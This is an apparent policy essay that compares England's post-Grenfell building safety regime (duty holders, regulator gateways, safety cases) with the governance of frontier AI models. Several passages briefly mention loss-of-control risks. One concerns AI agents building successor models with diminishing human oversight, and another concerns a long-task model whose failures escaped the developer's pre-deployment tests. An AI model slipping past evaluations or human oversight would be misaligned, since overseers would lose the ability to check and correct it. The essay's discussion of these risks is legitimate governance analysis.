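# Duty holders and staged approval gateways: the post-Grenfell building safety regime as a model for frontier AI safety cases

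## The building safety regime and the question it raises for AI

Parliament created a special regime for England's tall residential buildings in the Building Safety Act 2022. It covers higher-risk buildings, which are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high and have at least two residential units. Hospitals and care homes of that height also count during design and construction. The law places defined safety duties on particular people and organisations, known as duty holders. A single body, the Building Safety Regulator (BSR), must consent before construction starts and again before anyone moves in, and a digital safety record must be kept throughout the building's life.

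Nothing similar governs frontier AI models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. The companies that develop them largely decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release. Some researchers want developers to justify that decision in a safety case, a type of document long used in nuclear power and aviation. The building regime combines safety cases with named duty holders and staged approval. Parliament created it recently in response to the Grenfell Tower fire, whose causes two official investigations have described at length.

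### The fire at Grenfell Tower

Grenfell Tower was a 24-storey block of flats in west London. According to The Week (2024), Behailu Kebede, who lived on the fourth floor, called the fire brigade at 00:54 on 14 June 2017 because a faulty fridge-freezer had started a fire in his kitchen. The first engine arrived five minutes later, and by 01:21 firefighters had put out the fairly modest kitchen fire. By then flames had escaped through the window and set the outside of the building alight. They reached the roof by 01:27. The fire killed 54 adults and 18 children.

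The outside burned because a refurbishment had covered the tower in new cladding. The outer layer was made of aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a combustible plastic. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry, a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Martin Moore-Bick, concluded in its final report of September 2024 that these panels were the main reason the fire spread as it did, and that all the deaths were avoidable.

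The choice of panels is the part of the story that matters most for regulation. The client, the Tenant Management Organisation that managed the tower, wanted Studio E as its architect and manipulated the appointment to avoid an open tender, although Studio E had never overclad a high-rise building. The project team chose the panels to keep costs down. Neither the principal contractor nor the specialist cladding firm knew how the material behaved in a fire. Most people involved assumed the panels were suitable because other buildings had them. Everyone the Inquiry questioned about the choice said that checking it had been somebody else's job.

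Two checks could still have caught the mistake. The client had hired a fire engineering firm, Exova, to write a fire safety strategy. Exova produced three drafts, and each left the external walls for a later version. Nobody asked for that version, nobody sent Exova the details of the cladding, and Exova did not ask for them. The Inquiry panel thought this failure "probably critical", since a finished report would probably have exposed the problem. The local authority's building control department, which was meant to check the work against the regulations, also failed to catch the mistake. Many in the industry treated the government's guidance as a full statement of the law. The cladding panels passed the surface test in that guidance, but the test did not cover their core.

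The Inquiry also found that warning signs about such panels had been emerging since 1991 and that the government had not acted on them properly. Manufacturers of the cladding and insulation had manipulated fire tests and misled buyers, and two certifying bodies had not checked the manufacturers' claims carefully enough. Clearer roles on the building project would not have prevented this, and a regulator who reads a misleading test certificate may well believe it.

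### The Hackitt review

The law changed before the Inquiry had finished. Soon after the fire, the government commissioned a separate review from Dame Judith Hackitt, an engineer and former chair of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. In *Building a Safer Future*, Hackitt (2018) blamed ignorance of the rules, indifference to safety in favour of speed and low cost, confusion over who was responsible for what, and weak oversight with penalties too small to deter anyone. She thought these had together produced a "race to the bottom".

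Her description of the regulators shows why none of them saw the whole problem. During construction, the Health and Safety Executive oversaw the safety of workers and of the public around the site. Either the local authority or a private inspector, whichever the developer chose, checked the design and construction and consulted the fire service at certain stages. Once residents had moved in, the fire service took over fire safety in the common parts, and council environmental health officers held partly overlapping powers under a different statute.

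Hackitt also heard almost unanimous complaints about building records, which were often incomplete or kept on paper where the people who needed them could not get them. An owner might not know whether the builders had departed from the original design, and so could not tell how a later refurbishment would affect the building's fire safety.

Most of Hackitt's remedies came from elsewhere in British safety law, which since the 1970s had rested on the principle that whoever creates a risk should own and manage it. Construction firms already had duty holders for the safety of their workers, and operators of chemical plants and offshore oil installations already defended safety cases before the Health and Safety Executive. Hackitt proposed to extend both practices to protect residents of high-rise buildings. She added gateways, points at which a project must satisfy the regulator before it moves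 on, and a "golden thread" of building information. She insisted that the measures depended on one another and would fail if government adopted only some of them. She also expected stricter scrutiny at the start to make construction more productive without delaying new housing, a forecast tested in the regime's first years.

### The Building Safety Act in outline

The Act received Royal Assent on 28 April 2022. According to the Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities' *Building Safety Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022), those who commission, design and build become duty holders with formal responsibility for meeting building regulations. Once people move in, an accountable person, who may be an individual or a company, is responsible for fire and structural safety. A new building passes three gateways. The first, set by planning law rather than the Act, requires the planning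 authority to consult on fire safety before it grants permission. The second and third are hard stops, so construction, and later occupation, cannot lawfully begin without the regulator's consent. From the design stage onwards, the duty holders compile the golden thread, an up-to-date digital record of the building's safety information, and they hand it to the owner on completion. The accountable person must then keep assessing the risks of spreading fire and structural failure, take all reasonable steps against them, and justify those steps to the regulator in a safety case.

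This regime for higher-risk buildings applies in England. Wales chose its own arrangements, under which local authorities are to act as the building control authority for such buildings. The BSR was originally part of the Health and Safety Executive and became a separate body on 27 January 2026, according to the Ministry of Housing, Communities & Local Government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response* (2026).

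Thouria Istephan, an architect on the Inquiry's panel, welcomed the Act in 2024 but said that reform needed to go further. The panel called for a single regulator for the whole construction industry and licences for contractors who work on higher-risk buildings. The government accepted every recommendation addressed to it. By late February 2026, 12 of the 61 recommendations that the Ministry of Housing, Communities & Local Government tracks were complete.

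### How a frontier model comes into being

A frontier model starts with pretraining. The developer feeds a very large neural network enormous amounts of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts that text well. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical model as having a trillion parameters and being trained on text from the web with 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer then trains the model further. In one common method, people rate the model's answers and the developer trains it towards the answers they prefer. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, found that improvements in capability increasingly come from this later training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

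The developer then tests the model, including for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyber-attacks or biological weapons, and may bring in outsiders to probe it. The developer's own staff often start using the model before the public does (internal use). The developer can release the model over the internet, which lets it keep control and watch for misuse, or publish the parameters so that anyone can copy, run and alter them (open-weight release). Developers now spread their safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does less damage, according to a November update to the International AI Safety Report (2025).

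These stages do not follow one another as neatly as design, construction and occupation. A developer can send a model back for more training at any point, and internal use sometimes doubles as a test. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model trained for long tasks, and they saw failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had not detected. OpenAI suspended access and wrote new tests based on those failures. The account gives few details, but it shows that the company itself set the original tests, discovered their gaps and decided to suspend access.

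Frontier AI developers usually assess the risks of their own models. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, the company estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from its model before deployment, in areas such as cyber-attacks and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) presents the framework as a response to new legal requirements, including a Californian transparency law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers therefore have legal duties, but neither instrument requires a regulator's consent before release. In Britain, the AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models by voluntary agreement and has no power to block their release.

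### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Buhl and colleagues break it down into an objective, the arguments that the system meets it, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe, and the author has to show otherwise. A list of passed tests is not enough, because the author must also explain why passing them makes the system safe.

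The accountable person for an imaginary block of flats might argue that a fire in one kitchen will not spread to other homes. They would support this by claiming that the walls and doors between flats hold back fire and that nothing on the outside of the building will carry it upwards. The evidence would be inspection reports for the doors and a survey of the external wall. The argument would cover the building as it stands, so they would have to review it if the building were given new cladding. If anyone had needed to defend such an argument for the refurbished Grenfell Tower, a certificate for the surface of the cladding panels would not have been enough.

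Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an AI model. The case's objective is to keep the yearly probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model could not do such harm even if it tried. Experts first decide which abilities would be dangerous, and test results then have to show that the model falls short of them, with a margin for later improvements through better prompting or more training. Once improvements have used up the margin, the developer must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not vouch for it as sufficient, even for models of the near future.

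In the English regime, the regulator judges a project at the second and third gateways mainly against building regulations. The safety case applies later, once the building is occupied. Buhl and colleagues, by contrast, have in mind a safety case that the developer finishes before deploying a model. Their precedents are industries such as nuclear power and rail, where a regulator must approve the safety case before granting a licence.

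### The argument for a transfer

The case for borrowing from the building regime is that it fixed failures in construction that AI development shares, so the same design should help with AI too. Those failures are scattered responsibility, weak checks, lost information and the lack of any regulator overseeing the whole process.

The history does not fully support the first step. Parliament designed the regime to correct those failures, but only the regime's record in operation can show whether it has.

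The failures exposed by Grenfell resemble the situation in frontier AI to varying degrees. The resemblance is closest in checking, since builders could once choose their inspector and AI developers still assess their own work. The regulatory gap is arguably wider in AI, because several bodies had partial enforcement powers over towers, while no regulator has to approve a frontier model. The parallel with lost records is weaker. Models keep changing after their first tests, which is a good reason to want a continuous record but does not prove that developers lack one. The parallel is weakest for responsibility. At Grenfell, an architect, a contractor, a subcontractor and several consultants could all blame each other, whereas a single company usually trains, tests and releases a frontier model. Responsibility becomes divided later, when other firms build products on the model or alter published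 weights.

Even if both premises held, the conclusion would follow only if a regulator could tell a safe model from an unsafe one. The BSR can check a design against building regulations. For AI systems with much more dangerous capabilities than those of 2024, Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to assure safety reliably. Without a settled test, a hard stop might block harmless models or approve those with the most persuasive documentation.

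No law or published proposal appears to apply the whole building safety regime to AI, so the comparison must be inferred from building law and separate writings on AI. Buhl and colleagues argue for safety cases, and others have argued separately for government licences or compulsory incident reports, usually without reference to buildings. In Hackitt's scheme, though, the safety case depended on a named person to answer for it, records to support it and a regulator with the power to reject it, and she warned that adopting any one of these measures alone would not bring the change she wanted.

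## Who answers for safety in a building and in a model

The "accountable person" under the Building Safety Act is often a company. The Act gives safety duties to whichever individual or organisation holds a certain position, such as owning the stairwells, and requires a named individual in only a few cases. Those few requirements may matter more for AI than the rest, because it is usually obvious which company is behind a frontier model but may be unclear who decided to release it.

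### Roles in design and construction

*The Building Regulations etc. (Amendment) (England) Regulations 2023* created five roles that apply to nearly all building work in England and carry extra duties on higher-risk buildings. The client is anyone who has a project done for them. Clients must plan and oversee the project so that it complies with building regulations, allow enough time and resources for this, and share the relevant information they hold with designers and contractors. Designers are the businesses that draw up the design, and contractors are the businesses that do or manage the work.

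If a project needs more than one contractor, the client must appoint in writing a principal designer, who controls the design work, and a principal contractor, who controls the building work. Each coordinates the firms on its own side and shares information with the other. For a higher-risk building, the client must make both appointments before applying for approval to build. A client that leaves either post empty must do that job itself. One firm may hold several roles if it is competent in each, according to CIAT's *Building Safety Act*, guidance from a professional body for architectural technologists.

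A contractor must ensure that its work complies with the regulations, while a designer must take all reasonable steps to produce a design that would comply if built. Firms that do only part of the work must also consider the parts directly related to their own and report concerns to the principal designer or principal contractor. The excuse heard after Grenfell, that checking the cladding was somebody else's job, would no longer be acceptable, but a firm still has to understand a danger before it can report it.

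### Competence

The regulations therefore require individuals to be competent, which means having the skills, knowledge, experience and behaviours their work requires. The behaviours include refusing to do work that breaks the regulations and turning down work beyond one's abilities. An organisation must have "organisational capability", meaning policies, procedures, systems and resources that keep its people to the same standard. Trainees may work under supervision but cannot be principal designer or principal contractor. Anyone who stops being competent must tell the client or whoever hired them.

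Whoever hires a firm must check it first. On a higher-risk building, they must also ask whether the firm has received a serious sanction in the past five years, such as an order to stop work, a conviction under safety law, or a public inquiry's finding that the firm's action or inaction led to deaths. A sanction does not disqualify the firm, but the hirer must take it into account, and the client must keep a written record of the checks.

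This arrangement leaves the client to judge whether a firm is competent. A client that wanted an inexperienced architect, as Grenfell's did, would now have to record why it thought the firm competent, and a regulator or prosecutor could examine that record later. But the client could still appoint the firm without anyone else agreeing. The Inquiry panel has called for contractors on higher-risk buildings to be licensed, which would add an outside check.

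### Roles once people have moved in

The *Building Safety Act 2022* takes its test for an accountable person from property law. An accountable person is anyone who holds a legal estate in possession in the common parts of an occupied higher-risk building, or who has a legal duty to repair those parts without owning any of the building. Common parts include the structure, the exterior and shared spaces such as corridors. The accountable person may therefore be a freeholder, a council or a company run by the residents. Guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) confirms that it can be "an entity or person". The Building Safety Regulator's *Building safety toolkit* counts more than 4,000 accountable persons for over 13,000 buildings.

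Where a building has several accountable persons, the principal accountable person is the one who owns or must repair the structure and exterior. The others are responsible for their own parts of the building. A tribunal can settle disputes about who holds which role.

A person or body can run a building without being accountable for it. EG's *Managers and duties under the Building Safety Act 2022* reports that *Unsdorfer v Octagon Overseas Ltd* established that a manager appointed by a tribunal under landlord and tenant law cannot be an accountable person. The NFA, which represents the bodies that manage homes for councils, took a similar view of council housing in *Building Safety Bill 2021* (2021), while the law was still a bill. It advised those bodies that the council would be the accountable person for any building it owned, unless the managing body had a lease that made it responsible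 for repairs. If that reading is right, the council that owned Grenfell Tower would probably have been its accountable person. The Tenant Management Organisation would have had duties as the client for the refurbishment.

### Delegation and handover

An accountable person can pay a managing agent to carry out duties on its behalf, within limits, according to Keoghs' *Managing safety risks in high rise residential buildings new guidance*. The accountable person is still responsible for those duties. The NFA quoted the bill's explanatory notes, which stated that accountability would "always lie with the Accountable Person", whatever tasks a building safety manager took on.

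A principal designer or principal contractor whose appointment ends has 28 days to give the client a document explaining how it met its main duties. Its replacement must review those arrangements. Once the building is occupied, an outgoing accountable person must pass its safety case information to its successor, according to the government guidance *Safety case for a high-rise residential building*. The role follows ownership or the duty to repair, so a company that buys the common parts also takes on the duties.

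### When the law requires a named individual

In 2019 the housing ministry asked whether an identifiable individual should be responsible for building safety when the duty holder was a legal entity. Most respondents said yes, according to MHCLG's *A reformed building safety regulatory system* (2020), mainly because this would make it clear who was responsible. Opponents objected that the burden would be disproportionate for volunteer boards, that the individual might leave, and that no one person could have all the skills to justify such a liability.

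When a principal designer or principal contractor is an organisation, it must designate an individual to manage its work in that role, after taking reasonable steps to check that the individual is competent. The organisation remains the duty holder. The sections of the Building Safety Act that define accountable persons do not require an organisation to designate an individual in this way.

The government's draft bill of 2020 included a building safety manager for occupied buildings, with legal duties of their own. In its response to a committee of MPs, *Building Safety Bill* (2021), the government decided that the accountable person alone should hold the duties. It had heard that giving duties to both "blurred" the lines of accountability, and that few candidates would have the range of expertise a manager needed. Accountable persons would still have had to appoint a manager to assist them.

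Ministers dropped that requirement too in March 2022, this time mainly because of cost. Leaseholders had worried about paying for managers on salaries of roughly £60,000, according to Inside Housing's *Government scraps building safety manager under raft of Building Safety Bill amendments*, and the housing secretary, Michael Gove, said the change would avoid unnecessary costs. The Construction Industry Council's *Building Safety Bill Update March 2022* lists flexibility as another reason. The Local Government Association objected that scrapping the role would save money only if accountable persons employed nobody to manage safety, which would defeat the purpose of the law. The objection seems sound, because someone still has to do the work even though the law no longer specifies who.

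### Offences and the liability of officers

During construction, the authorities can order a firm to comply or to stop work. They also have ten years, up from one, to demand the removal or correction of work that breaks the regulations, according to Gowling WLG's *Building Safety Act potential personal liability*. In an occupied building, the regulator can serve a compliance notice on the accountable person and, in serious cases, prosecute. Local Government Lawyer describes one offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, for an accountable person whose breach places people in or around the building at critical risk.

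A company cannot be imprisoned, but the Act can make the people who run it criminally liable. Under section 161, if a company commits an offence with the consent or connivance of a director, manager, secretary or similar officer, or because of that officer's neglect, the officer also commits the offence. Section 40 adds a parallel rule to the Building Act 1984, which covers construction. Consent and connivance depend on what the officer knew, while neglect depends on what they did or failed to do. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, a court assessing neglect would consider whether the officer knew, or ought to have known, what reasonable steps to take. Kingsley Napley's *Director Liability under the Building Safety Act 2022 (UK)* (2025) warns directors to take particular care when signing safety documents.

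The legislation exempts unpaid directors of resident management companies from liability for offences in the running of an occupied building only if the company has appointed at least one paid director to help it meet its safety duties. UK Parliament's *Building Safety Bill completes passage through Parliament* (2022) describes the exemption more broadly, as removing criminal liability from unpaid directors of these companies.

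Officers' liability is limited because prosecutors must first show that the company committed an offence and then connect it to a particular officer. That should be easier in a small property company with two directors than in a large one where many people each knew part of the problem.

### How this differs from civil liability and from banking

Civil liability compensates people who have suffered a loss, whereas a regulator can enforce a duty holder's obligations before anyone has been harmed. The government also used civil liability after Grenfell. It planned to lengthen the period for claims over homes unfit to live in from six years to fifteen, and the amended bill let courts make developers and their associated companies pay for repairs.

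The difference matters most where the harm could be enormous. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that American law caps what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident at the maximum insurance available to it, and that the cap does not reduce the possible damage. Civil law can still influence conduct in advance. American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, not just by what was customary, so voluntary AI standards could matter in a lawsuit. The paper cites a 1932 case in which a court found a breach of the duty of care because a tugboat lacked a working radio receiver, although going without one was common practice.

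British banking rules place more responsibility on individuals. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, a person needs a regulator's approval before taking certain top posts, and the bank must set out in writing what that person is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in that person's area, the regulator can fine or ban them for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The building regulations also require some firms to designate an individual, but the firm chooses and vets that person itself. A director of a property company can be punished under section 161 only when the company has committed a crime. A court therefore often has to work out who was responsible for what after something has gone wrong with a building, whereas the banking regime settles this in advance.

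### The roles applied to AI

In building safety, roles depend on who has control. A principal designer controls the design, and a principal accountable person owns the structure or must repair it. By the same test, the duty holders for AI would be whoever decides how to train a model and, later, whoever can alter it or take it out of service. The matches in the table are inferences from the building rules.

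| Building role | Why they hold it | Closest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Commissions the work and sets its time and resources | The developer, or a company that commissions an altered version |
| Principal designer | Controls the design work | The developer, in choosing data, training methods and safeguards |
| Principal contractor | Controls the building work | The developer, in running the training |
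| Other designers and contractors | Do part of the work | Data suppliers and, in some cases, the computing provider |
| Principal accountable person | Owns or must repair the structure and exterior | Whoever can change or withdraw the model itself |
| Other accountable persons | Own or must repair another common part | A company that deploys the model in its own product |

For a model that customers reach over the internet, the developer holds most of the roles in the table. A bank that builds a customer service chatbot on such a model could answer for the chatbot's instructions, its users and the systems it can reach, because the bank controls them. Holding the bank responsible for what the model is able to do would make little sense, since the bank cannot alter the model's parameters. A company that trains the model further for its own purposes resembles an owner who refurbishes a tower.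 It would be the client for the new work and would have to show that the altered model was still safe.

When one company fills several roles, the people in those roles are less independent of each other. On a building site, the principal designer and principal contractor are often separate firms, and each must consider the other's comments. At an AI developer, their counterparts would be colleagues who report to the same chief executive. Assigning each role to a different person would at least show who was meant to raise a concern.

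### Three hard cases

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights and a stranger removes its safeguards. By analogy with refurbishment, the stranger is responsible for the alteration. This works if the stranger is an identifiable company, but many will be hobbyists. Building law solves a similar problem with householders by transferring most of their duties as client to the contractor they hire, but a hobbyist working alone has no contractor. That leaves the original developer, who can no longer withdraw the copies.

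Kierans and colleagues offer grounds for holding the developer partly responsible. They think AI companies should remain responsible for harm from misuse of their systems, just as nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators failed to take adequate security measures. A developer could reasonably have to answer, at release, for alterations that are cheap to make and easy to foresee. Making it answer for every later version would go further than building law, which gives a designer no duty over a refurbishment it had no part in.

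The second case is a model that one company trains in another's data centre. Under the building rules, a contractor is a business that carries out, manages or controls building work. A computing provider that only rents out machines does none of these for the training, and may not know what its customer is training. It is more like a firm that hires out cranes. But it does control the site's physical security, and could share responsibility if someone stole the model from there. Building contractors may not start work until they are satisfied that the client knows its duties, and this rule would transfer well. Before a very large training run, a computing provider could have to check that the customer knows its legal duties.

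The hardest case is a model built largely by AI agents. Kierans and colleagues cite a warning that developers may use their most advanced systems internally to help build successors, with diminishing human oversight. The building regulations recognise as designers either individuals with the right skills or organisations whose systems keep their people competent, and an AI agent is neither. It could count as a tool for which people remain responsible, which is roughly how Kierans and colleagues describe the US aviation regulator's approach. It might also resemble a trainee, who may do design work under supervision but not lead it.

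Both answers need a human who can check the work. If agents choose the training data and write the code faster than anyone can review it, the designated person could sign for a design they do not understand. A strict reading of the competence rule would then bar the firm from taking on the work. Under a less drastic version, the firm would be judged on its methods for checking its agents, much as organisations are judged on their systems under the building rules. The regulator would then need a way to tell whether those methods worked, and it is far from clear that anyone has one.

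### The objection that AI has one evident developer

The many firms involved in Grenfell could blame one another, whereas a frontier model usually has a single developer. One could argue that AI therefore doesn't have the problem that duty holders solve, and that a statute could just name the developer as responsible for safety.

The objection is largely right about outside companies. The five construction roles would add little to a law about a model that a single company builds and runs. They become useful when other firms alter or deploy the model, but even then the control test mostly determines who is responsible.

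Responsibility can also become unclear within a company. A chief executive who approves a release relies on reports from the people who tested the model, secured it and designed its safeguards. Each group may assume that another has covered a particular danger, as the drafts of Grenfell's fire strategy left the external walls for later. It was clear which company ran the Fukushima nuclear plant, yet Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that Japanese nuclear governance before the 2011 disaster had encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance. That research concerned the governance of an industry, so it is only indirect evidence about a single firm.

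Leading developers do say who makes the final decision, which weakens the claim that nobody is in charge. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the chief executive or someone they designate decides whether to deploy a model, after advice from an internal safety group. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 gave such decisions to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. But the companies wrote these policies and can rewrite them, and naming the final decision-maker does not establish who was meant to check what. Kierans and colleagues complain that developers' governance is often too opaque for outsiders to judge.

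An AI law should therefore probably borrow, above all, the designated individual and the written record of why the firm thought that person competent. Banking rules also require a regulator's prior approval and a statement of each person's responsibilities. The objections from 2019 would still apply, since executives leave and no single person understands every part of a frontier model. A developer could answer them by designating several people, one for each major decision. The decision to use a model internally would need its own designated person, because a model can do harm inside the company before anyone has to approve its release.

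## What the regulator checks at the three building gateways

Suppose a developer wants to build a 20-storey block of 150 flats in Leeds and sell it to a housing association on completion. Most of the rules for gateways 2 and 3 are in *The Building (Higher-Risk Buildings Procedures) (England) Regulations 2023* (the "procedure regulations"). Gateway 1 is part of planning law and is much weaker.

### Gateway 1: advice on the planning application

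The developer first needs planning permission from the council. Because the block is tall and contains flats, an application for full permission must include a fire statement, a standard form covering matters such as the site layout, access for fire engines, water supplies for firefighting and the fire safety principles behind each building. *Building safety*, the government's 2021 guidance, said the statement should be short and did not have to show compliance with building regulations. Applications for outline permission are exempt, since developers can leave details such as layout until later.

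The council must consult the Building Safety Regulator (BSR) before granting planning permission. *Purpose of Planning Gateway One*, published by the regulator, explains that the BSR assesses the application against national standards and ignores local policy. The BSR sends the council formal advice on any fire safety concerns that affect land use, normally with notes on matters that may come up at later stages. The council decides how much weight to give the advice.

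The council could therefore grant permission even if the BSR had warned that fire engines could not get close enough to the block. The developer would then pay for a detailed design that the BSR might reject at gateway 2. The procedure regulations set no deadline for gateway 1, which follows the planning timetable, and they do not make it an offence to disregard the BSR's advice. The 2021 guidance used the term "hard stop" only for gateways 2 and 3.

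Gateway 1 also covers a slightly different set of buildings from gateway 2. It includes student housing but not care homes, so the developer of a tall care home may reach gateway 2 without earlier advice from the BSR.

### Gateway 2: approval before construction

Before any work starts, the developer, as client, must apply to the BSR for building control approval. The developer can pay a consultant to submit the application, but must then sign a statement that the information is correct. The application includes the building's height, the use of each storey and the number of flats, and names the principal designer and principal contractor.

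The BSR learns most from the attached documents. The plans must show that the block would comply with all applicable building regulations. The client sets out the design principles and standards behind the plans in a compliance statement, and also submits a fire and emergency file, which the BSR passes to the fire authority. The remaining documents cover how the project is run, and include a competence declaration, plans for controlling the construction work and any design changes, and a plan for reporting serious safety problems.

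The BSR must decide on a valid application within 12 weeks of receiving it, or within a longer period that the applicant agrees to in writing. It must consult the fire authority, and the sewerage company if the block would stand over a drain or sewer. They normally have 15 working days to respond. For work on an existing tower, such as new cladding, the BSR has eight weeks to decide.

The BSR must approve the application unless it finds one of the faults listed in the procedure regulations:

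- the application or a document with it does not meet the formal requirements;
- there is too little detail to tell whether the work would comply with building regulations;
- the plans show that the work would break building regulations;
- the client's procedures would break, or would probably break, the rules on competence, design changes, record-keeping or incident reporting.

The rule about detail would have mattered at Grenfell, where the fire strategy never covered the external walls. The Building Safety Regulator could now reject an application with a gap like that without proving that the cladding was dangerous.

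If the BSR finds a fault, it can reject the application and give its reasons. With the applicant's written consent, it can instead approve the work subject to requirements. In Leeds, it might let the builders put up the frame but forbid them to attach any cladding until it has approved a revised plan of the external wall. Such requirements add smaller stops during construction. The BSR can also order the client to report when work reaches a certain point, and to leave specified work uncovered for a time.

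Starting without approval is a criminal offence, according to the government guidance *Building control approval for higher-risk buildings*. The BSR can also issue a stop notice if builders start without approval or continue past a point that required further approval. The client must give at least five working days' notice before work begins, and the approval expires if construction has not reached a defined stage within three years.

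### Applying in stages

If the developer wants to dig the foundations before it has finished designing the upper floors, it can submit a staged application. The first application would include full plans for the foundations, a summary of the plans for the tower above, and an estimate of when each later stage will start. Each later stage needs its own application with full plans, and no work on that stage may begin until the BSR approves the application.

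The BSR considers staged applications case by case. A staged application saves the developer time, but if the BSR later objects to the weight or layout of the tower, the foundations will already be in the ground and the developer may have to make expensive changes. The BSR may also find it harder to refuse a project that is already half built.

### Late decisions and appeals

If the BSR misses its 12-week deadline, the developer still cannot build but has six weeks to ask the Secretary of State, the minister responsible, to decide instead. If the developer does not ask and the BSR still has not decided within those six weeks, the procedure regulations treat the application as rejected. They also protect the BSR from prosecution for missing the deadline.

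Under this rule, a slow regulator never lets an unchecked design through, but the developer bears the cost of the delay. That cost depends heavily on how quickly the BSR works in practice.

A developer whose application fails has 21 days, not counting public holidays, to ask the BSR to review its decision, and the BSR has 13 weeks to reply. The developer can then appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which can overturn or change the decision if the BSR got the facts or the law wrong, acted unreasonably or did not follow the proper procedure. The same rules on late decisions, reviews and appeals apply at gateway 3.

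### Gateway 3: a certificate before occupation

When the block is finished, the developer applies for a completion certificate. It submits plans of the work, up-to-date versions of the main documents approved at gateway 2 and a log of changes. It also signs a statement that, to the best of its knowledge, the building complies with building regulations. Each principal designer and principal contractor must declare that they fulfilled their duties. If one of them will not sign, or has gone out of business, the developer must explain why the declaration is missing.

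Because the housing association will be the accountable person, the developer must also give it the building's safety information. The association must then confirm that it can access the files and that they contain enough information for it to understand, operate and maintain the building. Both sign a statement to the BSR that the handover has happened. A new owner can therefore object to poor records before anyone moves in.

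The BSR has eight weeks to decide, unless the applicant agrees to a longer period. It consults the fire authority again and must arrange an inspection of the finished building. According to the guidance *Applying for a completion certificate*, it also compares the original documents with the updated ones and reviews the log of changes.

At gateway 3, the BSR must issue the certificate if, after taking all reasonable steps, it is satisfied that the building is complete and complies with building regulations, that the documents are complete and accurate, and that the handover has taken place. Otherwise it must reject the application. Unlike at gateway 2, it cannot approve the building subject to requirements. The applicant also bears a heavier burden than at gateway 2, where the BSR can refuse only if it identifies a fault on the list.

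Even then, the certificate is "evidence (but not conclusive evidence)" that the building complies, so a court could later find that it does not.

Under the *Building Safety Act 2022*, the accountable person for a part of the building commits an offence if someone lives in one of the new flats there before the BSR has issued a certificate. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, an unlimited fine or both, although a reasonable excuse is a defence. If the housing association already owned the block in Leeds, it would face prosecution, even though the developer had to obtain the certificate. The association also has to register the block with the BSR after the certificate is issued and before people move in. Letting people live in an unregistered building is a separate offence with the same maximum prison term.

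The offence of moving people in too early applies to new buildings, new flats in existing towers and conversions that create a higher-risk building. It does not apply to a refurbishment that adds no homes, so existing residents can stay in their homes without a completion certificate. The client still needs approval before starting the work and a certificate at the end.

Unpaid bills can also hold up a certificate. The building safety levy, a charge on larger residential developments, came into force on 1 October 2026, according to CIAT's *Building safety levy for England* (2026). Where the levy is due, the BSR cannot issue a certificate until the council or another collecting authority confirms that the developer has paid in full. The BSR also withholds certificates from applicants whose BSR fees are overdue.

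### Moving into part of the building

If the lower ten floors in Leeds are ready months before the rest, the developer can apply for a partial completion certificate to open them early, but only if it submitted a strategy for partial completion with its gateway 2 application. The BSR again has eight weeks to decide and must inspect the finished part. It must be satisfied that this part complies with building regulations and that the association has received the safety information available so far.

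A developer that runs short of money late in the project must submit a change to its strategy to the BSR before it can rent out a few floors. The requirement makes sense because people would be living below a construction site, and the designers need to plan escape routes and fire protection for that.

### Why developers can no longer choose their inspector

Before the reforms, the developer in Leeds could have chosen who checked its work. The BSR is now the "only option" for higher-risk buildings, in the words of the 2021 guidance.

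Under the old arrangement, inspectors were supposed to protect the public but competed for work from the developers they inspected. An inspector who demanded expensive changes risked losing the next project to a more lenient rival. This could weaken the checks even if no developer pressured an inspector.

Developers still pay for the checks, through fees to the BSR, but they can no longer take a project to another inspector if they dislike the BSR's decision.

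The council's own building control department checked the Grenfell refurbishment, so competition between inspectors does not explain what happened there. The council also owned the tower, so it was checking work on its own property. Giving the job to a national regulator removes this conflict of interest too.

If the developer in Leeds also builds a row of houses beside the tower, it can usually choose the council or a private firm to check them. Within the tower, even small jobs in a resident's own flat can fall to the BSR. In its 2026 consultation *Improving proportionality and building safety outcomes in building control*, the government acknowledged that rules aimed at "systemic industry failure" had caught residents making minor changes. It still wanted the BSR to remain the sole authority for work in buildings like the tower, partly because splitting that role would make the rules less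 clear.

AI developers can choose whether outsiders test their models, and which outsiders do it. A law that required outside testing but let developers pick the tester would recreate the conflict of interest that Parliament removed for tall buildings.

### The safety case comes later

The developer has taken the block through all three gateways without submitting a safety case. Under the *Building Safety Act 2022*, the principal accountable person must prepare a safety case report "as soon as reasonably practicable" after the building becomes occupied, so the housing association in Leeds will write it after its first tenants move in.

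The report must contain the accountable persons' risk assessments and briefly describe what they have done about the risks. The government guidance *Preparing a safety case report* calls for much more. The association could take some of this from the developer's files, such as the materials in the external walls and the number of staircases. But it also has to describe which residents would need help to evacuate, how it inspects the fire doors and tracks repairs, and how its senior managers find out if standards slip. Much of this depends on who lives in the building and how the association runs it.

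The BSR examines the report when it assesses the building for a building assessment certificate. The association cannot apply for the certificate until the BSR directs it to. It then has 28 days to submit the safety case report, its strategy for involving residents, and information about its system for reporting incidents. If it fails to apply without a reasonable excuse, it commits an offence.

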